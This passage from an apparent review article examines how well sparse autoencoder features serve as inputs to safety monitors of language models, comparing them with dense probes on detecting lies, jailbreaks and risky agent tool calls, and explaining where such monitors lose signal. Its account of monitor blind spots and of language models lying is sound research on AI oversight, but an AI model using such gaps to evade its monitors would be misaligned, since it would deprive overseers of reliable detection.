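All of the improvement comes from the linear part of the error, so R² falls, as Engels and colleagues saw in larger SAEs. They also found that on individual tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error mostly didn't. Allowing more active features did reduce the nonlinear error. Larger dictionaries also seemed to reduce it at some other layers, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

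They then extrapolated the curves to dictionaries larger than any they had tested. The fitted curve for total error levelled off above the line for nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size. This conclusion depends on the fitted floor being a real limit, which is uncertain.

### Three possible sources

To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or anything else that a small set of directions can't represent. An SAE learns the most common features, and it learns them imperfectly. The error then has three sources:

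e = features not yet learned + dense structure + error the SAE introduces

| Source | Where it mostly appears | What might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | Linear error | More features, or features for more relevant text |
| Dense structure | Linear error | A part of the description that isn't sparse |
| Error the SAE introduces | Nonlinear error | A better encoder or more accurate directions |

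If the SAE has no feature for a concept, the monitor receives no reading for that concept. Error introduced by the SAE instead gives the monitor wrong readings, such as a strength of 2 for a concept whose true strength is 5.

Engels and colleagues tested this account on artificial activations. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, so they knew every feature in them, and then hid some features and added noise. Their estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to the SAE's output. The method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on properties of SAE features that a model's true concepts may not share.

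They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, starting from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent. The second SAE's features were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the nonlinear part contained no features to learn, the second SAE should have done far worse than the first, so the two parts probably don't match the proposed sources cleanly.

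Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part to the reconstruction, the downstream loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more recovery than expected for the linear error. Earlier work that they review found that SAE errors damage predictions more than random noise of the same length. Follow-up studies found that SAE errors do about as much damage as a step of the same length in the direction of the difference between two real activations. The error therefore resembles real variation in activations more than it resembles noise, which is a reason to expect that some of it would be useful to a monitor.

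### Missing features and clinical text

Large dictionaries lack some concepts that their models know. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an earlier finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them.

If missing features cause much of the error, an SAE with fewer concepts to cover should leave less linear error behind. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby tested this by training SAEs only on medical text, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The text was mostly exam questions, with about 195,000 examples and 50 million tokens. They compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same sizes, which Google had trained on general text.

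The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance at every level of sparsity. When the researchers repeated the linear test on the 9B model, the medical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map predicted less of it, so a larger share of the error was nonlinear. These results fit the missing-features explanation, and so do the feature labels. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and for disorders of taste, while the Gemma Scope features that the researchers list for comparison include ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

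The medical SAEs' advantage may come partly from familiarity with these particular texts. The researchers gave every example the same format so that the SAEs wouldn't need to use features on the layout of the text. They also tested interpretability on 49 million tokens from the collection used for training, and the paper doesn't describe a separate test set for the reconstruction results.

Even so, the result gives designers of monitors an option that takes less compute than a huge general dictionary: training an SAE of ordinary size on the kind of text the monitor will read, such as transcripts of coding agents. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example more relevant to safety, in which SAEs trained on general text had no features for a model's refusal behaviour, while SAEs trained on chat data did. The drawback is that a narrow SAE learns features for whatever is common in its training text,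 so it may still have no feature for misconduct if misconduct hardly appears there.

### Weak encoders and the amortisation gap

An SAE can also have a suitable feature and fail to activate it. Its encoder computes all feature strengths in one pass, using weights that it learned in advance. The older method, *sparse coding*, searches for the best strengths separately for each activation:

choose z to minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

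D is the dictionary of directions, and λ sets how strongly the search favours codes with few active features. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) compare the two approaches in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the best sparse code an SAE's encoder can produce and the optimal code an unrestricted search could find. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

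*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an encoder can miss a feature. Three concepts share an activation with two entries. Their directions are (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which are 120 degrees apart. When their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation is (0.17, 0.30). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and sets the negative value to zero. It outputs a strength of 0.3 for the first concept and misses the other two. The rebuilt activation is (0, 0.30), so the error is (0.17, 0).

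A search over the same three directions detects the second concept, which the encoder missed, because it can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 for the first two concepts. It can't detect the third, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. As in the earlier pentagon example, that loss happens inside the model.

Cui and colleagues prove that an encoder of this kind is the best possible for a simple SAE when the concepts' directions form regular shapes like this one. The encoder recovers all the true concepts only if they are so rare that two are almost never active together. The theorem doesn't describe a standard SAE exactly, because it leaves out the learned constants that most SAEs subtract before activating a feature.

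### The compressed-sensing threshold

Whether a search could do better on real activations depends on how many concepts share them. The theory of *compressed sensing* studies when one can recover a long list with few non-zero entries from a shorter list of measurements. If there are N possible concepts and at most K are active at once, recovery is possible when the number of entries in the activation, M, is above roughly

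K × ln(N/K)

This assumes that the concepts' directions are suitably spread out, as random directions would be. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE's encoder can't recover every such code, even above the threshold, when K is at least 2. Before setting values to zero, the encoder computes N numbers, all weighted sums of the same M entries. These numbers can vary in only M independent ways, so they can't reach every combination of active concepts.

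*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active. The formula gives 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 entries. In the paper's experiments, recovery became reliable at about twice the formula's value, which would be about 1,840 here. Many language models have activations with 4,096 entries, so a search could in principle recover the concepts. Reading out all the concepts with a linear map would take about 20,000 entries. However, nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, how many are active at once, or whether its directions are spread out enough.

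More flexible encoders have done well in small tests. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt trained two SAEs on GPT-2, one with the usual encoder and one whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. The second had slightly lower error (5.5 percent against 6.1) with fewer active features (31 against 36). Its features also scored much higher on an automated test of their descriptions, with a median of 0.83 out of 1 compared with about 0.6. Developers had kept encoders simple partly because they worried that powerful ones would find features the model doesn't use. The experiment shows that a stronger encoder need not make features harder to describe, but it doesn't directly test whether the model uses them.

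### Would a better search over the same dictionary be enough?

In March 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. They built artificial activations from known concepts and directions so they could check whether each method recovered the concepts' true strengths. They scored each method by matching its features to the true concepts and averaging the correlations, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

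| Directions | How the method finds the strengths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | Search | 0.95 or more |
| Learned together with the search | Search | about 0.75–0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | Search | about 0.15–0.4 |

The first row shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the concepts. The SAE encoders did not recover them, and replacing the encoders with a search over the same dictionary made almost no difference. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because its directions were wrong and no choice of feature strengths could correct that. With 5,000 concepts, the cosine between the learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. A TopK SAE activated about ten features, which was the correct number, but only 3 percent of them were the right ones.

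Sparse coding doesn't solve this at scale either. When it had to learn its own directions, its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts, and real language models may have far more.

The encoder may still be part of the problem, and the paper calls it the bottleneck in one appendix. With only 100 concepts, the TopK SAE learned good directions, with a cosine of 0.93. A search over those directions scored 0.87, while the TopK encoder's own codes scored 0.35 to 0.45 in a separate experiment of the same size. The test conditions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better inference helps once the dictionary is good.

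In tests on language models, the benefit of replacing an SAE's encoder with a search varied. When Engels and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 9B SAEs and kept the dictionaries, the total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger benefit for unusually compact dictionaries, in which each direction has only a few non-zero entries. With seven non-zero entries per direction, a search over the same dictionary raised the loss-recovered score by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. With 30 entries, the encoder accounted for most of the disadvantage compared with an ordinary SAE of equal size.

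These findings can both be true because *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, while the March test measured whether the features matched the true concepts. A search can combine several features with wrong directions into a good reconstruction, but a monitor reading one of those features would still get a misleading value.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained classifiers on codes from Gemma 2 2B for eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.8 percent with sparse coding, 94.6 percent with a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent with the original activations. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks, but the differences are small. Nobody can check whether the sparse-coding features match the model's true concepts.

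Searching is also slow. On one graphics processor, the search in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* handled about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder. A company could still monitor everything with an encoder and run the search only on flagged transcripts, but that wouldn't help with cases the encoder misses.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE feature is a single direction, so it can only represent how strongly something is present. Some concepts vary along more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and it takes two numbers to locate a point in the circle's plane. Researchers call such a concept a *feature manifold*.

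Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle. Each feature was active on one arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. Adding features, up to dozens of them, made the arcs narrower and slightly lowered the training loss. The researchers worried that SAEs might use most of a dictionary on common manifolds in this way and never learn rarer concepts.

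They describe the choice with a sum over concepts:

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which concept i appears, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those tokens when the SAE assigns nᵢ features to that concept. Suppose an SAE has eight features left to assign. A circle appears on 10 percent of tokens, and eight more tiles would reduce its loss from 0.05 to 0.03, which lowers the total loss by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The SAE could instead learn eight new concepts, each appearing on one token in 10,000 and each lowering the loss by 1 on the tokens where it appears. This lowers the total loss by only 8 × 0.0001 = 0.0008, so training favours the extra tiles, even if one of the rare concepts is a sign of deception.

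How bad this gets depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n features reduce a manifold's loss in proportion to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that the SAE discovers grows in step with the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is now the number of features in the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger discovers only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million features discovered just 3 million concepts.

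Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. The firing rates of Gemma Scope features suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, and SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions had a β of about 0.05. Together, these values would put real SAEs in the bad regime, where they waste many features on manifolds. But a real concept can usually be present weakly or strongly, so its points also vary in their distance from the centre. When they added this variation, extra features stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. They consider this the strongest argument that real SAEs do not waste many features on manifolds.

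They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, where neighbouring tiles would have nearly identical directions. In some SAEs, they found 10 to 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours had stopped firing, so the pairs weren't tiles. But the check can only rule out very fine tiling. Twenty-four features spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of just under 0.97 with their neighbours, so the check would miss them, and a manifold with more dimensions could hold many more features at that spacing.

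More recent evidence supports tiling in real SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares several SAE designs and finds that they represent manifolds through groups of features. Each feature is active in one small region, and only the whole group describes the concept. This doesn't establish how much of a dictionary such groups use. But if a warning sign lies on a manifold and a monitor's short list of features includes only one of its tiles, the monitor will miss the cases that fall on the others.

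More features can reduce this kind of error, but the monitor's designers then have more pieces to find and put back together. A different kind of feature could describe the whole manifold at once. One option is the blocks of directions that Fel and colleagues tested on a vision model. Another is the features of a bilinear autoencoder, which depend on products of the activation's entries and can therefore describe curved shapes. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) shows some clear examples that the researchers selected over about an hour, as well as the first four features, which were not selected. One of those four responds to words like "world" and "global" at one end and to "believe" and "think" at the other, so a feature of this kind can still mix unrelated concepts.

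## How does detection accuracy change with the number of features read?

Researchers have to measure how many features a logistic regression fitted to limited data needs to match a dense probe, because theory doesn't predict the number. The simplest test uses the same kind of data that the monitor was trained on.

### A curve for GPT-2

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, measured how detection accuracy changes with the number of features read on a grammar task. GPT-2 Small had to finish sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna handed a book to" with the other person's name. It got 239 of 300 prompts right and 61 wrong.

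Moghadasi and Ghaderi encoded layer 8 activations with a 24,576-feature SAE and averaged each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. They ranked each feature by the gap between its averages on failures and successes, relative to its spread. They then used logistic regressions to predict failure from the top-ranked features.

| What the probe read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.839 |
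| 5 features | 0.838 |
| 10 features | 0.837 |
| 20 features | 0.872 |
| 50 features | 0.920 |
| 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Full activation (768 entries) | 0.929 |

The flat stretch from one to ten features has a simple cause. In 45 of the prompts, the object changing hands was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of them, compared with 19 of the other 255. The top feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which are exactly the counts for that phrase. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC equals half of (1 + share of failures caught − share of successes flagged). A rule that flags every prompt containing "the keys" therefore scores

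½ × (1 + 42/61 − 3/239) ≈ 0.838

The probes that read up to ten features did no better than a search for one word. The other nine features apparently respond to the same prompts as the first. In four repetitions with newly generated prompts, the top-ranked feature was always another member of this top ten. Ranking features one at a time favours such duplicates because it doesn't account for what each feature adds to those already on the list.

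The curve rises after that because features further down carry information about the other 19 failures. If the "keys" prompts still get the highest scores, an AUROC of 0.927 means the probe ranks one of those 19 failures above an ordinary success about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the word search.

The upper half of the curve is based on only 19 failures, so it is uncertain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ranked the features on all 300 prompts, including the ones they later used for testing. With 24,576 features to choose from, some will separate 19 failures from the successes by luck, so the scores for 20 to 100 features are probably too high. This selection did not inflate the score for the full activation. The last three scores in the table differ by less than the variation between test folds, so they don't show which input is best.

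The top feature's published label is about cryptographic keys, but the prompts were about keys that one person hands to another. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted the feature from the activation, GPT-2's accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent instead of rising. A monitor can still detect the failure with a feature that doesn't cause it, but anyone who read the label would have misunderstood what the monitor was detecting.

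### Tool use by agents

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) compared dense probes with feature probes on AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. Before each step, one probe predicted whether the step required a tool. Another predicted whether the next tool call would be low-risk (such as a search), medium-risk (such as writing a file) or high-risk (such as changing a password or running a command).

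The tool-need probe read 200 features from GPT-OSS 20B and 2,000 from Gemma 3 27B, and the risk probe read 1,000 from each model. Even with this many features, these probes did worse than dense probes on every measure when both kinds were tested on held-out steps from the dataset used for training.

| Measure | Gemma: dense | Gemma: features | GPT-OSS: dense | GPT-OSS: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
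| Tool need, accuracy | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Risk level, accuracy | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Risk level, macro-F1 | 0.855 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.699 |

F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all risk levels, weighting each level equally. Tatsat and Shater's main results list lower macro-F1 scores for the feature probes than this table does (0.62 for Gemma and 0.64 for GPT-OSS), but the table's figures match the scores calculated from their counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

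Accuracy overstates how well the risk probes work. For GPT-OSS, 876 of the 987 steps in the feature probe's test were low-risk, so a probe that always answered "low" would score 88.8 percent. The share of high-risk steps caught is more informative. The feature probe caught 49 of 69 (71 percent) with 20 false alarms, and the dense probe caught 64 of 83 (77 percent) with 8. The two probes had different test sets, so the comparison is less exact. Still, each GPT-OSS tool-need test had nearly 2,000 steps, so chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

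Some of the gap may arise because Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before running the SAE. A dense probe gives the same weighted sum whether the averaging happens before or after the weighting. The order matters for an SAE because its encoder sets weak values to zero. Suppose a feature's encoder subtracts 1 before applying ReLU, and the dot product is 8 on one token and 0 on the other 31. Encoding each token separately gives a strength of 7 on that token. Averaging first gives a dot product of 0.25, so the feature reads zero and the monitor misses the signal.

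### Deception

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that dense activations and SAE features worked almost equally well for detecting lies in Gemma-2-27B, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In their most useful comparison, they trained a logistic regression on half of each of four datasets of lies and tested it on the other half. They asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and read the activations from this follow-up.

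| What the model lied about | AUROC, dense | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is a human or an AI | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Knowing a user's gender, which it had to keep secret | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knew how to do something hazardous | 0.79 | 0.76 |

At this layer, the SAE evidently preserved nearly everything about these lies that a logistic regression could use. But the classifiers could use all 131,072 SAE features, so the result doesn't show how a list of 16 or 100 would perform. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on a separate collection of lies and tested them on these four datasets. Both kinds of logistic regression scored close to chance or below it on three of the four, so their similar scores on those three mean little.

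### Jailbreaks

The largest gaps come from SAEGuardBench, a benchmark for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, reports these AUROCs:

| Model | Dense | Features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | 0.213 |
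| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.051 |

The score of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing. To cause this, an SAE would have to lose all the usable signal that lets a dense probe score 0.867, which is hard to reconcile with the near parity that Moustafa and colleagues found. The same score could come from a set-up error, such as giving the SAE activations on the wrong scale, or losing the signal in averaging, as in the example above. Rahman's project page omits how many features the probes read and how they combined tokens, so this score is weak evidence about what SAEs discard.

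Rahman found that the gap persisted at other layers, with wider SAEs and with nonlinear classifiers, so an unlucky choice of layer or classifier probably isn't the cause. Rahman's explanation, illustrated earlier, is that training for reconstruction discards low-variance directions that separate the classes. In Rahman's analysis of safety-related directions, one component accounted for 13 percent of the variance in the reconstruction but 58 percent of the variance in the reconstruction error. That fits the explanation, although a component can account for much of the error's variance without separating the classes.

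Another result suggests that the classifiers were also hard to fit. Probes that read both the features and the full activation reached 88 to 106 percent of the dense probes' performance. Their input included everything the dense probes read, so a figure of 88 percent means that the thousands of extra inputs made the fit worse. The same problem may have held back the probes that read only features.

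The small gap on the 70B model is also hard to interpret. The dense probe made no ranking errors, so the jailbreaks must have been very easy to tell from harmless prompts in that model's activations. The 70B model is also the only large one of the four, and one model is too few to conclude that the gap shrinks with size.

Tests on artificial activations avoid some of these doubts because the researchers know which concepts are present. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dense probes for the 4,096 most common concepts had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. Mislabelled examples can't explain that gap. However, the dense probes were trained on up to two million activations, far more than anyone has for a real warning sign.

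### Comparisons that favour features

Classifiers that read sparse autoencoder (SAE) features sometimes outperform those that read the model's hidden states directly. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report this for safety-related text classification in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, with macro-F1 scores above 0.8 for the SAE features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) similarly recommends SAE-based probes over raw activation probes when little computing power is available during monitoring.

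The SAE probes in the second of these papers read each feature's maximum over the tokens, which suits features well. If one token in a long transcript signals concealment, the maximum of a concealment feature comes from that token, however much ordinary text surrounds it. The maximum of a raw entry is much less informative, because many concepts share each entry and the highest values of different entries come from different tokens. For a fair comparison, the dense probe should therefore score every token before the maximum is taken. Otherwise the result may reflect the pooling more than the features.

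Features can also help a detector that learns only from safe examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), switching one such detector from activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Ignoring some of the features, chosen by how often they fired on safe text, raised the AUROC by another 0.119 on GPT-OSS 20B and 0.090 on Gemma-4-26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on four other models. Reading fewer features can help because a detector can't learn which ones to ignore without unsafe examples.

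### Why reading many features restores accuracy

A classifier that reads enough features can match a dense probe even if none of the features means anything. Suppose that a monitor reads k numbers, each the dot product of the activation x with a random direction rᵢ. A logistic regression on these numbers computes

v₁(r₁·x) + v₂(r₂·x) + … + vₖ(rₖ·x) = (v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₖrₖ)·x

A probe that reads k random directions is a dense probe whose weights are a mixture of those directions. Once k reaches the number of entries in the activation, mixing the directions can produce any weights, including those of the best dense probe.

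With fewer directions, the monitor gets part of the way. If the activation has d entries with equal noise in each, k random directions capture on average a share k/d of the squared distance between the two classes. For an activation with 768 entries and a dense probe with an AUROC of 0.92, this gives:

| Random directions read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 384 | 0.84 |
| 768 | 0.92 |

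A classifier may need more features with a real SAE than in this model, because the encoder sets most of them to zero. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so fewer features may capture most of the relevant information.

Research on image classifiers has found the same effect. *Concept bottleneck models* predict an image's class only from the named concepts they detect in it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which these models kept the original network's accuracy once they used at least about half as many concepts as there were entries in the activation, even if the "concepts" were random words.

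When a probe reads a large number of features, matching a dense probe is therefore weak evidence that the features are meaningful. The full dictionary for GPT-2 has 32 features for every entry of the activation, so we would expect a probe that reads all of them to come close to a dense probe whether or not they correspond to real concepts. The same applies to the deception result with 131,072 features. The result for 100 features on GPT-2 is stronger evidence, since the probe scored an AUROC of 0.927 and the simple model predicts only 0.70 for 100 random directions. However, Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose those features by their relation to the label, and the best of many random directions, chosen the same way, would also score above 0.70.

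### How well do random features do?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors with 100 entries each, built from 3,200 known concepts of which about 20 were present at a time. The SAEs were set to match the data, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true concepts and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the concepts they found were among the most common ones.

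Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on real language models. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions that rebuild the activation stay random while the encoder learns. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. For ordinary tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or a review's sentiment, they selected one or five features based on their relation to the task's label and trained a classifier on those features.

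The main reported result is that a single feature gave an accuracy of 0.69 with random parts and 0.72 without. The random version in that comparison is the frozen decoder. But a monitor reads what the encoder produces and never uses the decoder, so the frozen encoder is the better test of whether the monitor's inputs are meaningful. These are the accuracies for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, where guessing scores 50 percent:

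| SAE | Layer 12, 1 feature | Layer 12, 5 features | Layer 19, 1 feature | Layer 19, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 72.1% | 84.9% | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Frozen decoder | 69.2% | 79.7% | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| Frozen encoder | 63.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.2% |

Training the encoder adds about 8 points of accuracy when the classifier reads one feature and 9 to 12 points when it reads five. At layer 19 with five features, the classifier makes nearly twice as many errors with a random encoder as with a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. That overstates these results, although the random encoders do much better than most people would expect.

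Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, which has 73,728 features at these layers. Among that many random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, the one closest to any given target has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, compared with a typical value of 0.02. If two topics are 10 standard deviations apart along the best direction and the noise is equal in all directions, they are 0.9 standard deviations apart along this closest random direction. A threshold halfway between them is right 67 percent of the time. A random feature can therefore look like a concept detector when the task is easy.

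A third version, the "soft-frozen decoder", came closest in reconstruction (0.79 of the variance explained, against 0.85) and in a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Its directions can move during training as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a true concept. But it can reach 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), thirty times the typical value for unrelated directions. The soft-frozen SAEs can therefore learn a good deal about real concepts, so their success is weaker evidence about random features than the paper suggests.

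A feature that predicts deception with 70 percent accuracy doesn't necessarily represent deception, because the best of 70,000 random features might do nearly as well. To test for this, the monitor's designers would need to repeat the selection using a random encoder with the same number of features, and to choose the features without looking at the test cases.

### Counting the features behind a decision

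The length of the list is only an upper limit on how many features a reviewer has to read, since a monitor may give most of them little weight. De Santis and colleagues propose the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC) as a measure. For each decision, they calculate the size of each concept's contribution as the absolute value of the concept's value times its weight. They then add up the contributions from largest to smallest and count how many are needed to reach 95 percent of the total. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. For example, if five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count is 3 because the first three make up 9.6 of the total of 10.

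De Santis and colleagues used SAEs to find concepts inside image classifiers. They had GPT-4.1 name each concept and mark which images contained it, then trained a new layer to predict those marks. The table compares the accuracy of the original networks with that of versions in which an average of five concepts accounted for each decision, and with the average accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30 concepts.

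| Images | Original network | NCC of 5 | Average, NCC of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

Limiting each decision to about five concepts lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. The models could choose those concepts from a much larger vocabulary, with 278 concepts for birds and 2,648 for ImageNet, so the result doesn't apply to a monitor with a fixed list of five features.

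De Santis and colleagues then replaced the names of the bird concepts with phrases like "bird pizza" and repeated the marking and training. The real concepts gave better accuracy than the random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about the same accuracy at 10 or more. High accuracy is therefore evidence for the names only when few concepts contribute.

High accuracy with few features can still be misleading. De Santis and colleagues tested an earlier method in which an image could be marked positive for a concept only if it showed one of the bird species assigned to that concept. Predicting a concept was then almost the same as predicting the species, and using random words as concepts gave close to the original network's accuracy with an NCC of about 1.5. The risk labels for agents' tool calls may have a similar problem. Tatsat and Shater assigned them with keyword lists, and the high-risk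 list includes tools for registering users and changing passwords. The five leading features they list for Gemma's risk probe all concern passwords, accounts or logging in, so these features may respond to the vocabulary that defined the label rather than to danger more generally.

Nobody appears to have calculated NCC for a safety monitor, but Tatsat and Shater ran a related test on ten steps per model. They set the most important features to zero and checked whether the tool-need probe's output changed. For GPT-OSS, zeroing 10 of the 200 features changed 4 of the 10 outputs. For Gemma, zeroing 200 of the 2,000 changed only one. A reviewer might therefore explain many of the GPT-OSS probe's warnings from about ten features, while explaining one of Gemma's could take hundreds.

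## Do a few features hold up better on unfamiliar inputs or with little training data?

Dense probes usually outperform probes that use only a few features when the test data resemble the training data. But a deployed monitor will encounter prompts, languages and tricks that were not in its training data, and its designers may have only a handful of confirmed cases of misconduct to train it on. Many researchers expected probes with few features to do better under these conditions.

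### Why fewer inputs might help

A linear classifier with many inputs can fit patterns that arise by chance. With k inputs, it can usually separate randomly labelled examples perfectly if there are fewer than about 2(k + 1) of them. That limit is about 7,200 examples for a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, but only 34 for a probe using 16 features, provided the designers picked the features without looking at the examples. A 16-feature probe that classifies all of a thousand examples correctly has therefore almost certainly found a real pattern.

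Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the idea at Google DeepMind in March 2025. They divide what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise appears only in the particular training examples, and enough data overcomes it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source of the examples but fails elsewhere, while the true signal holds everywhere. The researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few features would be more likely to learn the true signal. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each represented by one feature or a small group of features.

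### New jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants something harmful. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public collections. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also made some prompts harmless without changing their wording, for example by asking how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and ways of making prompts harmless that were not in the training data.

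The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that read one feature could not fit the training set. Probes that read about 20 features fit it and did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar data. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

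Part of the loss occurred before feature selection. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, about 27 times the loss. For the SAE with extra chat training, the losses were 0.0024 on familiar data and 0.039 on unfamiliar data.

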